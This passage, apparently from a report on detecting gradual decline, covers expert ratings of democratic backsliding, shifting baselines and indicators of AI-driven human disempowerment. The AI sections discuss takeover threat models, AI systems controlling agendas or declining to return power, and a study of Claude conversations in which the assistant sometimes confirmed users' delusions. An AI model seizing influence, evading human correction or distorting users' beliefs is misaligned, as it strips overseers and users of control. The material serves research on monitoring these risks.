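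If every expert became stricter by 0.02 points a year, the world average would fall by 0.2 over a decade, far more than chance would explain, even though no country had changed. Recruiting more experts would make this false trend look more certain, because it would reduce the random error but not the error that all the experts share.

Changing standards can also hide a trend. If democracy deteriorated by 0.2 points while experts grew used to the decline and became 0.2 points more lenient, their average rating would stay flat.

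Little and Meng offer several reasons why experts may have become stricter. The internet makes abuses easier to discover, and press coverage of backsliding has grown quickly. They cite a similar argument that human rights monitors record more violations because they have become better at finding them. Expectations may also matter. According to *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, some disappointed observers took the end of democracy's expansion as evidence of decline.

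Little and Meng also suspected an echo chamber among experts based in the United States. In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, Gorokhovskaia (2024) replied for Freedom House, which publishes a rival index, that most of its analysts work outside the United States.

V-Dem's statistical model allows for some experts being harsher than others. Knutsen and colleagues acknowledge that it probably could not correct the ratings if all of a country's experts became stricter at the same time. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked new experts who rate recent years to also rate selected earlier dates, going back to 1900, which should encourage them to apply one standard to the past and the present.

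### Tests for pessimism

Knutsen and colleagues looked for signs of growing pessimism among experts in V-Dem's data. If experts everywhere had become more pessimistic, ratings should have fallen in most countries and on most questions. Between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's index of electoral democracy fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11 and showed no clear change in more than 100. In the countries that declined, experts lowered their ratings of freedom of expression and the treatment of civic groups more often than their ratings of the conduct of elections. These patterns are good evidence against a uniform bias, but weaker evidence against one that mainly affects vague questions or countries already in the news.

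V-Dem's experts can also revise the scores they gave in earlier years. Knutsen and colleagues expected pessimists to lower them, but revisions were rare (under 1.4%) and did not lean towards pessimism. This test is less convincing because an expert who has become stricter may apply the new standard to the latest year without changing the old scores, which would create a false decline.

In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those eligible. Of the participants, 88% thought democracy had declined around the world over the past decade. The researchers asked about half of them, chosen at random, about the world before their own country, and the rest in the opposite order. If pessimism about the world affects how experts judge individual countries, those asked about the world first should have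 rated their own country's trend lower.

The researchers also asked about a local trend unrelated to democracy, the quality of restaurants. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement).

| Trend in the expert's country | Own country first | World first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
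| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Thinking about world democracy made the experts significantly more pessimistic about restaurants, but not about democracy at home. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can separate world trends from the subject they know best. The experiment is too small to establish that, because the interval for democracy includes an effect as large as the one for restaurants. One survey question is also a weak way to induce pessimism in people who have been reading about backsliding for years.

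The researchers compared these answers with ratings the same experts had already given V-Dem. Among experts on the same country, those who were more pessimistic about the world had recorded somewhat steeper declines. Marquardt and colleagues call this link small, and it is small on a scale of 0 to 1, but the average decline these experts recorded on the main democracy questions between 2012 and 2023 was only 0.03. The researchers' estimate of the link implies that experts who saw no world trend would have recorded almost no decline.

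Experts who see erosion at home may assume that it is happening elsewhere, so their pessimism about the world may be a result of what they see at home rather than a cause of their ratings. Their ratings also followed their view of their own country more closely than their view of the world. The tests therefore make it unlikely that pessimism explains the steep declines in particular countries, but they cannot rule out a bias as small as the average global decline.

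### Four to six years

In January 2025, V-Dem published figures on how often people react in time when their country is in steep decline. According to the same figures, 54% of democracies, including Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland, have had no backsliding since 1994.

Democracies that start backsliding usually become autocracies. Between 1994 and 2023, backsliding began in democracies 64 times. In 41 of these cases the country became an autocracy, in eight it remained a democracy, and in 15 the outcome was still open. The breakdown rate among the settled cases is 84%. It would drop to 64% if the country remained a democracy in all 15 open cases. Since 1900 the rate has been about 80%.

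About half of the countries whose democracies broke down soon restored them, as Zambia and the Maldives did. In successful recoveries, the decline stopped within four years of its start, on average, and reversed within six, which is about one electoral cycle. V-Dem found that independent courts, fair election authorities and a united opposition helped countries recover. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy has returned to its former level after a decline that lasted more than a decade.

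These averages cover only declines that ended in recovery, so they do not prove that speed caused the recoveries. A would-be autocrat's clumsiness, for example, may explain both the recovery and its speed. Recent declines also lower the averages, because only the short ones have had time to end.

The start of the four to six years can be identified only in hindsight, because V-Dem dates a decline from the first negative changes that eventually become substantial. This rule also excludes small declines that stopped early, so the 80% figure overstates the danger to a country whose ratings have just slipped a little.

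Ratings also take time to show a clear change. In V-Dem's data, Knutsen and colleagues found more clear declines when comparing ratings five years apart than one year apart, and the most when comparing ratings ten years apart. By the time the ten-year comparison is available, recovery has become very rare.

### How long defenders take to agree

*Alarm or Caution* (Somer and McCoy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, covers 25 countries that have backslid since 1990. Only four had returned to their original quality of democracy, and only Sri Lanka had stayed there for more than five years. Nine were still declining, six had begun to recover and then slipped again, and six had only recently begun to recover.

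This record is much gloomier than V-Dem's, partly because the rules differ. Somer and McCoy leave out rapid collapses such as coups and require a country to regain its original score. They count a decline as backsliding only if it lasts at least five years and adds up to at least 0.1 on V-Dem's 0-to-1 index of liberal democracy. This rule suits historical research, but it can't confirm a decline under way until at least five years have passed, and successful countries stopped theirs within four years on average.

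Politicians and citizens can judge whether democracy is declining without waiting for a researcher's rule, but they often disagree. Somer and McCoy call this *regime uncertainty*, doubt about whether a government is dismantling democracy or only pursuing policies its opponents dislike. Each step the government takes may be legal, and many have popular support.

In 2010 the Turkish government held a referendum on 26 constitutional amendments as a single package. Most were popular reforms, but several made it easier for the government to fill the courts with loyalists. Some democrats judged the amendments one by one and voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". Others saw a pattern in the government's earlier actions and called the threat imminent. A third group shared that fear but voted yes anyway, hoping to keep the government on a democratic path. Opposition parties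 formed a broad coalition for the 2023 elections, which they lost, but still wavered over whether they were fighting an ordinary election or defending democracy.

Somer and McCoy give no average for how long opposition parties take to agree, and their cases vary widely. In the United States, Senate Democrats split in March 2025 over whether to force a government shutdown in response to the Trump administration's actions. They united in threatening one by late January 2026, after immigration officers had killed two American citizens in Minneapolis. In Venezuela, opposition parties took about 15 years to unite.

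The Venezuelan delay was not mainly caused by a failure to notice the decline. Within about five years of Hugo Chávez's election in 1998, his opponents had tried to remove him through a coup, a general strike and mass protests. When those failed, they split between contesting elections and boycotting them. Their warnings also hurt their side. After they denounced the result of a 2004 recall vote as fraudulent, they struggled to persuade their supporters to vote in local elections later that year.

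If the window is four to six years, Venezuela's opposition was far too slow to agree on a response, while the American Democrats' pace leaves time to act. Even after agreeing, the opposition still has to win an election or a court case. Somer and McCoy recommend that democracy's defenders learn the early warning signs from other countries so that they can agree sooner. V-Dem has observed that leaders usually attack the media and civic groups first, which suggests where to look.

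### When unusual becomes normal

An opposition also has to persuade the public, whose idea of normal may have shifted with the decline. Researchers call this a *shifting baseline*. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how quickly people's baseline for weather shifts.

Researchers collected 2.18 billion posts that Twitter users in the continental United States wrote between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts that mentioned the weather and compared the temperature with that county's average for the same week in 1981–1990. Some places had warmed or cooled much more than others since then, so the researchers could test whether people still commented on unusual temperatures after living with them for several years.

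People commented more about the weather when cold weeks were unusually cold and when hot, humid weeks were unusually hot. But after about five years of the same unusual cold, the extra comments disappeared. Interest in unusual heat seemed to fade even faster, though those estimates are less precise. Moore and colleagues calculate that people judge the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years earlier, with the most recent of those years counting most.

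The researchers scored the mood of posts that did not mention the weather and found that unusual cold and heat continued to worsen it long after people had stopped remarking on the temperatures. They conclude that people had changed their expectations without adapting to the conditions.

A steady change looks small, however far it goes, when people judge it against a baseline that moves with it. If they compare each year with the average of the period two to eight years earlier, their baseline is about five years old, so steady warming of 0.05°C a year always feels like 0.25°C, whether the total so far is half a degree or four degrees. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to high-emissions climate projections, 26% of the years this century were cooler than people would expect.

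The high street in the previous section would lose 0.1 percentage points of its share of shopping trips a year. Residents who compared it with five years earlier would always see a shortfall of about 0.5 points, which is less than the ordinary monthly noise of 0.6 points. A control chart can detect the decline only because its normal level stays fixed. If an agency kept updating that level from recent data, the chart would miss the decline too.

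It is unclear how far this applies to politics. Twitter users are not a cross-section of the public, and people experience weather every week but elections only every few years. Still, the contrast between comments and mood suggests that complaints can fade while harm continues. A survey that asks whether people are able to do something, such as get a court to hear their case, is therefore probably a better guide to decline than the number who protest.

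### Concepts that widen and narrow

Even if their memory of the past stays fixed, people may change what they count as an instance of a problem. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments on this. In the simplest, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For half of the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 trials. By the end, these students called dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The judgments of students for whom the share stayed at 50% did not change.

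The effect persisted when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, when the drop was sudden, and when they told participants to be consistent. Offering $10 to the five most consistent participants seems to have weakened the effect but not eliminated it. It also appeared in more complex judgements. In an experiment with 48 people, those for whom threatening faces became rare began to see ambiguous faces as threatening. In another, participants acted as an ethics board, and those for whom unethical research proposals became rare began to reject ambiguous ones.

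A shift in experts' standards could make a shrinking problem look constant. If coups and stolen elections became rarer, for example, experts might start to judge milder abuses more harshly, and their ratings would not show the improvement.

Gradual decline is the opposite case. In another of the experiments, the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50% for some of the 22 participants, and those participants became less likely to call a given dot blue. If political abuses become more common, people may likewise stop counting the milder ones as abuses, which would hide part of the decline. The same mechanism can therefore produce either error at issue in the dispute over expert ratings.

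Judgements do not always widen when cases become rare. People searching a picture for a target, for example, tend to miss targets more often when there are few of them. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that which effect appears depends critically on whether people receive feedback on their answers. Experts who rate democracies never learn the right answer, so in that respect they are more like the students judging dots.

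### Slow change as yes or no

The way researchers present a trend also affects whether people notice it. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, reports experiments with 799 people in total. In one design, described in PreventionWeb's *How clear and simple data visualizations bring climate crisis home*, one group saw a chart of a town's temperatures and the other saw a chart of whether the town's lake had frozen each year. Both charts reflected the same warming, but the lake-chart group judged that climate change had affected the town more.

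The average difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.26 to 0.54). If one person were drawn at random from each group, the one who had seen yes-or-no data would give the higher rating about 61% of the time. The effect is moderate, but changing a chart takes almost no effort.

Yes-or-no data, which record only whether each reading is above or below a cut-off, contain less information than the full measurements. Even with the best cut-off, a slow trend in noisy data takes about 16% longer to detect. An agency should therefore keep the full measurements for its own tests and use the yes-or-no version to explain the result.

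Whether a defeated president leaves office is an easily understood yes-or-no test, but by the time a president refuses to go, the courts and the press may have been weak for years. A more useful test would cover something that usually fails early, such as whether the government obeyed every court ruling against it that year. If parties agreed on such a test before any government was accused of failing it, they would have less to argue about when one did.

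## Indicators of human influence as AI takes on more work

Courts, elections and a free press make governments answer to people. Governments also have a practical incentive to look after their citizens because they depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove this incentive, and that other institutions would then drift away from people's interests too, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

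### From needing people to managing without them

Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people, whatever their leaders' motives. A factory needs workers who turn up and customers who can pay. A government needs taxes on its citizens' wages, and officials and soldiers who carry out its orders. Songs, jokes and political ideas survive only if people repeat them. All of these suffer if they serve people badly enough, because people can strike, emigrate, refuse an order or stop listening.

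The next step in the argument is that AI supplies the same things more cheaply. If AI does a job better than a person, a company that keeps the person loses business to one that doesn't, so managers come under pressure to replace staff they would rather keep. A government that can raise most of its revenue from AI companies and run its offices with software has less to fear from citizens who stop working. In culture, AI systems could write most of what people read and watch, and ideas could then spread even if they didn't suit the people who hear them.

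Losses in one area make losses in the others more likely, a reinforcing feedback like the kind that kept Lake Veluwe murky. Companies that profit from AI can spend more on influencing politicians, while people without wages can spend less. AI could also give governments great power over what citizens believe, and citizens who can't agree on what is happening find it hard to organise. Laws that might have protected people's place in the economy then become less likely.

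Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become permanent and might even end in human extinction, since the resources needed to support billions of people would have other uses. They think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, because a system that faithfully serves a company still helps that company manage without people.

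### Who would lose influence

Critics dispute where the lost influence would go. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay that accepts parts of the argument, wages may disappear, but people would still own the machines and receive the income from AI's work. If AI systems somehow earned wages, competition between them could push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything left over. Economic power would still belong to people, but it would become very concentrated because only a small fraction of them own much capital.

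The essay applies the same reasoning to the state. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI systems are truthful and do what they want, these people would learn that they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. The essay's rough personal estimate is that everyone losing power under these conditions is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with goals of its own.

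Defenders of the hypothesis reply that competition leaves leaders little choice. Suppose that, of two rival companies relying on AI, one tells its AI to win and the other tells its AI to win while keeping people in charge. If human oversight takes time or money, the first company will tend to win, and its own managers may by then have little say in what it does. The outcome depends on how much time and money oversight takes and on whether governments can require it of every company at once, and neither side has good estimates of these.

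This dispute affects what an indicator should measure. If the critics are right, most people could lose their influence while a few owners kept all of it. An index that compared people as a whole with AI systems would then show no problem.

Petr Jedlička raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that they depict societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. Real societies interpret what is happening to them and react through political movements, social conflict and resistance to pressure. Expectations alone can have large effects, as in a bank run. Jedlička therefore expects reversals and sudden shifts where others expect a smooth decline. His historical examples show that people can resist a technology, but not that resistance would be strong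 enough this time.

The critical essay also suggests postponing most work on the problem, because a gradual loss of human influence gives people time to understand it, and powerful AI could help them respond. Other slow changes make this doubtful. AI might help economists agree on why American workers' share of income is falling, but Venezuela's opposition parties noticed their problem early and still took years to unite.

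### Three proposed measures

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for the economy, culture and the state. They include AI's share of GDP (the value of everything a country produces), the share of widely consumed culture that humans make, and the complexity of laws.

AI's share of GDP would show how far production has stopped depending on people, but statisticians would have to estimate it separately because national accounts divide income between workers and owners. An estimate based on spending would understate how much of the work AI does. If an office task costs $20 when a worker does it and $1 when AI does it, an office that gives AI 90 of every 100 tasks spends $90 on AI and $200 on people. AI then accounts for 31% of the spending but 90% of the tasks, and the gap widens as AI gets cheaper.

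The measure also leaves out ownership, so it doesn't distinguish a country where AI produces half the output and every household owns part of it from one where ten families own it all. If the worry is that governments will stop needing their citizens, the share of tax revenue that comes from people's work is probably a more direct indicator.

The share of culture that people make would show whether AI is replacing writers, musicians and film-makers. It would miss the influence of software that chooses what each person sees, since an AI system could fill a feed entirely with human work. It is also a poor measure of demand. The critical essay points out that people could still steer culture through what they choose to watch and pay for, even if AI made all of it.

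Measuring AI's share of new articles will become harder as AI improves. Suppose the share rises from 20% to 50%, while software that recognises AI writing goes from catching 90% of it to 40%. The measured share would rise only from 18% to 20%. Changing thermometers partway through a temperature record causes the same kind of error, except that here the software gets worse because AI writing is changing.

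A rise in the complexity of laws would be a reason to look closer, because citizens and legislators can't oversee rules they don't understand, and AI makes long texts easy to write. But a law that hands all welfare decisions to an AI system might be one sentence long, and many laws became complicated long before AI could draft them. AI can also explain a long law to anyone who asks, so laws could become more complex while people understood them better.

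### Heavy use can mean more power or less

That last problem affects every figure on how much people use AI. Such figures are the easiest to collect. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, gathers indicators of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and government as signs of gradual disempowerment. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, objects that many proposed measures don't separate uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. For example, if all programmers use AI to write all their code, they may be building things they could never have built before.

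Two town planning offices where 90% of staff use AI every day would get the same score on an adoption survey, even if people in the second had almost stopped deciding anything. In the first office, officers might use AI to find old decisions and spot errors in applications, which leaves them more time to visit sites and argue about difficult cases. In the second, they might approve whatever the AI drafts, usually within a minute.

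People can gain more control over results by handing over decisions, as the critical essay on gradual disempowerment argues. A patient who lets a good surgeon make the decisions during an operation is more likely to get the outcome they want. People lose influence by delegating only if they can no longer get what they want or change the arrangement.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists distinguishing AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence among the research priorities of Kulveit and colleagues. The post on measurement suggests adding interviews with people who use AI in a given job, asking people whether they feel they have lost control, and checking whether they can predict what a system will do. It contrasts an artist who can carry out a particular vision with one who types prompts and picks from the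 results. A reply to the post adds the example of the piano, a machine that lets people compose music they could not compose with their voices alone.

Testing whether people can predict an AI's recommendations is probably the most useful of these suggestions. Each year, a researcher could ask planning officers what the AI will recommend in ten new cases. Falling scores would mean that the officers understood the system less well, however often they used it. The test would not identify officers who can predict the system perfectly but have no power to overrule it.

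### Counting the people who decide

Another way around the adoption problem is to count who makes the decisions rather than how much AI is used. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose this in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research institute RAND. They build on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups combine their members' preferences into decisions.

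In this theory, a coalition is *decisive* if it gets its way whenever all its members agree. It is *minimal* if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. In a committee of five that decides by majority, the minimal decisive coalitions are the ten possible groups of three. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

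The table applies this to the committee as AI systems take over its seats one by one.

| Seats held by AI | Minimal coalitions with only people | Mixed | Minimal coalitions with only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose AI systems replace people one at a time on a five-member committee that decides by majority vote. The people's share of seats falls by the same amount each time, but the first replacement removes six of the ten three-person majorities that could pass a decision without AI. After the third, people can't pass anything without an AI vote, while the AI systems can pass whatever they agree on. Counting the possible all-human majorities therefore gives an earlier warning than counting seats, which is useful because no single change in a gradual process looks alarming.

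Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people can lose this kind of power. The table shows *AI enfranchisement*, in which AI systems gain a say in decisions. In *human disenfranchisement*, people leave the deciding group, as when a bank stops having staff review loan applications. In *agenda control*, an AI system shapes which options reach the people who decide. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three because people never learn about the options it removes.

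A simple list of members would not show agenda control. If an AI system reduces 200 job applications to five and a panel of people picks one, the list would show only people. An analyst could correct for this by counting the AI system as a member of every decisive coalition, because no applicant can get the job without passing its filter. But the analyst would have to know that the filter exists and how much it removes, and organisations seldom publish either.

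In the model's end state, one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how far a society is from this point. A human dictator would also meet this condition, so an analyst would need to report who belongs to the coalition as well as how concentrated power has become. The same figures would also reflect the critics' concern about a few very powerful people.

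Boudreaux gives three reasons why the end state would be hard to reverse. AI systems in charge would have to choose to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected organisations would be slow and expensive. Moon and Boudreaux advise governments and organisations to track the number of people in decisive coalitions, and to consider minimum numbers for areas such as democratic government, critical infrastructure and the military.

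They have so far published a model and metrics but no record of real organisations. Collecting one would be feasible for formal bodies such as credit committees and immigration tribunals, which have written rules about who decides. It would be much harder for markets and for informal decisions, where a person may formally hold the authority but follow the AI's advice every time.

Boudreaux suggests other trends that could reveal a change in human influence, such as how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task the AI handles. The override rate is hard to interpret alone. If an AI system makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and staff catch 80 of them, they override 8%. If the rate later drops to 1.6%, the system may have improved to 20 errors, of which staff still catch 80%. Or it may still make 100 errors, of which staff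 now catch only 16. Only a test with known errors would show whether the AI had improved or human oversight had weakened.

### A million and a half conversations

AI companies can observe some of these indicators directly because they hold records of what people ask their systems to do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that took place between 12 and 19 December 2025 on the consumer version of the AI assistant Claude. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

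One study of individuals rather than institutions defines a conversation as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in keeping with their values. By this definition, someone who asks AI to write a public comment about a plan to clear a forest loses influence if the comment misstates their view, even if they could have written it themselves.

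The researchers could seldom observe a user's real values, so they measured the *potential* for such harm. One AI model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. A conversation counted as severe for beliefs if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion, and severe for actions if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

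| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those on software development. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 each day involving severe distortion of beliefs. In about one conversation in 5,600, the user had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, such as saying "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. The true rate of regret is probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to complain about advice they followed.

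The ratings may be less reliable than they look. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the person's on a four-level scale. That test is easy to pass, since a model that always answered "mild" would come within one level of every human rating except "severe". Small error rates also matter when the events are rare. The severe cases for beliefs amount to about 1,150 conversations, and if the method wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, about 750 of them would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not precise estimates.

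Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation. Ratings were below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, but not where they had adopted false beliefs. This counts against relying on people's own reports to detect a loss of influence, at least where the loss consists of believing something untrue.

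### Could the rise come from a different mix of users?

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, they used a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

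Part of the rise came from people increasingly talking to Claude about personal matters, where such cases are most common. But the rate also rose within those subjects. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025, but the rate climbed over several months, whereas a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump.

A changing mix of users could explain the rest. Signs of vulnerability, such as a personal crisis or isolation, became much more common in the sample, and conversations with vulnerable users had higher rates of disempowerment potential. Sharma and colleagues doubt that people's lives had become so much harder in a year. Vulnerable people may have become more likely to give feedback, or users may have become more willing to talk about their problems.

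Better models could also have raised the rate even if the number of harmful conversations stayed the same. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month. Of these, 500 are complaints about basic failures and 30 have moderate or severe potential, a rate of 3%. A year later, a better model has reduced the complaints to 200 and nothing else has changed. The rate is now 30 out of 700, or 4.3%. The same shift could happen within each subject, so comparing subjects would not reveal it.

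Anthropic acknowledges that the data can't separate these explanations. Following the same users over time would remove the effect of newcomers, although it would not show whether the same people had become more open. Giving each new model an identical set of user messages would show how much of the change came from the model, providing something like the untreated lake in the Wisconsin experiment.

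Even a genuine rise would not directly measure gradual disempowerment, which concerns people's influence over institutions. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link. Before AI agents compete with people independently, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If those teams win because they are faster, and the people in them have given up much of their judgement, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it.

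### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment data can help show whether employers need people less, which is an earlier step of the argument. *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for one in six American workers. The researchers followed 25,000 firms over the five years to April 2026. These firms employed 4.6 million people with known occupations in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers ranked more than 730 occupations by how much of their work AI could affect.

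| Yearly employment growth since November 2022 | Least exposed occupations | Most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Ages 22 to 25 | 2.0% | −3.8% |

Over nearly three and a half years, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew by about 7% in the occupations least exposed to AI and shrank by about 12% in the most exposed ones. Employment fell substantially among software developers and customer service workers in this age group. The effect hardly shows in the overall figures because the group made up only 7.4% of the workers in the sample.

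The kind of AI use seems to matter too. The researchers classified occupations by whether people mostly delegate whole tasks to AI or mostly work through them with it. Young workers' employment was weaker where delegation was common but had no clear relationship with collaborative use. Two occupations that use AI equally may therefore fare differently, which supports the objection to simple adoption figures. However, the classification is based on the use of Anthropic's products, and workers may use other systems differently.

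This gap widens by 5.8 percentage points a year, so it is easy to detect, unlike the decline in workers' share of income. Even if monthly figures fluctuate by two points around the trend, with an autocorrelation of 0.8, the trend formula gives a detection time of a little over two years.

The cause is much harder to establish. The Stanford researchers cite a study that found the same age pattern in Denmark but no connection with whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Another attributed the fall in junior hiring to remote work, and a third found signs that part of the decline began before ChatGPT. But a study of American job histories found that firms that adopted AI cut junior jobs sharply relative to firms that didn't, and Stanford's own analysis found that the pattern persists after allowing for interest rates and remote work. Several other studies have found little or no effect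 on total employment.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also tracks 12 economy-wide signs of the explosive growth that could follow if machines replaced most labour. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence of such growth, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two is capital's rising share of income, which is the same change as the fall in workers' share and so is no better as evidence about AI.

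Fewer jobs for young people may be an early sign of a loss of human influence, even while their older colleagues still run the firms. Today's junior staff become the senior staff who can judge whether an AI system's work is any good. If a profession stopped training beginners, a shortage of experienced people might not become apparent for ten years or more, and training replacements would then take about as long again. A fall in the number of new entrants to law, medicine or engineering would give a warning well before the skills disappeared, unless firms found another way to train people.

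### Slowing down, or only a trend

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that methods like time-series forecasting might detect disempowerment before its worst effects, once researchers have defined it more clearly. Most available measures could show only a trend. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which each loss of human influence makes the next one easier and nothing pulls that influence back up. In that case, AI's share of GDP and the number of committee seats it holds would drift, with no restoring force whose weakening could serve as a warning.

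If Jedlička is right about resistance, such a force may exist. For example, voters might punish a government that replaced too many officials with software, and the next government might rehire some of them. If resistance weakened, these reversals would become slower and slower. The records are far too short to show this. A reversal might take one or two elections, while Stanford's monthly series covers five years and Anthropic's feedback sample little more than one year.

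One recent model, by researchers at MIT, does include a threshold. In it, AI gives people such good answers that they stop learning things for themselves. Their learning had also added to the general knowledge that everyone shares, so that knowledge shrinks. Modestly accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but when it becomes very accurate the harm outweighs the benefit. The tipping point arises because general knowledge needs constant effort to sustain it.

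A simpler model shows whether anyone could see such a point coming:

dG/dt = L · G² / (1 + G²) − d · G

G is the stock of general knowledge, L is the effort people put into learning, and d is the rate at which knowledge is lost. The first term depends on G because what people already know makes further learning more productive. A high level of knowledge can last only while L is more than twice d. Below that, G collapses towards zero. The recovery rate at the high level is d × √(1 − 4d²/L²), which falls to zero at L = 2d, as the theory of critical slowing down predicts.

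If knowledge fades over about 30 years as experienced people retire, its rate of loss, d, is about 0.033 a year. If AI gradually reduces learning effort from 4d to 2.1d, just above the tipping point, the autocorrelation of yearly data rises from 0.97 to 0.99. The standard error in a 50-year window is about 0.03, so this rise would be too small to detect even though the tipping point is real.

Knowledge that goes out of date quickly would give a clearer signal. For answers about current software, d might be 2 a year, and the same change would raise the autocorrelation of monthly data from 0.87 to 0.95. With ten years of data, that increase would be a little under twice the standard error. That is still a weak signal, and ten years is a long time to wait for it when AI is changing so fast.

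In this model, the level of knowledge is a much better indicator than its fluctuations. It falls by 63% before the threshold, so regular tests of what people know would reveal the decline much earlier. These tests would be simple to run if examiners kept the questions comparable from year to year and did not allow AI in the exam room.

A low level of human influence would not show that people had lost it permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human influence from 0 to 1 and defines permanent disempowerment as losing that influence together with every realistic means of restoring it. People who had delegated most decisions but could take them back next week would score low without being permanently disempowered. The score also depends on judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count, so careful analysts could score the same society differently.

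## Tests of whether people can still take control back

Offices and clinics are much easier to disturb than ocean currents, so people can test their recovery directly instead of inferring it from variance and autocorrelation. A manager can switch off the AI for a week, or insert a wrong recommendation among the right ones, and record what the staff do.

Switching the AI off measures the recovery rate directly. A team's output may fall on the first day without AI, then climb towards the level people can sustain by themselves. The recovery rate is the speed of that climb, and a slower climb the next year would suggest that the team is losing its ability to work without AI. The AI has to stay off while the team recovers, because if output returns only when the AI is switched back on, the test shows that the team depends on AI but not whether it could manage without it.

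These tests don't need decades of data, but each takes at least as long as the recovery it measures. A team may relearn a task in weeks, while a country that had stopped training engineers would need years.

### Endoscopists on days without AI

Colonoscopy provides some of the best evidence on how people perform when AI is withdrawn. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. Whether it was used depended on the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

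*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

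Poland suspended its national screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The clinics performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors and different patients could each lower the detection rate. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and found almost the same effect, but they did not know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients.

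The AI-assisted results are another reason for caution. Endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is below the unaided rate before AI was introduced. Either the doctors had lost more skill than AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

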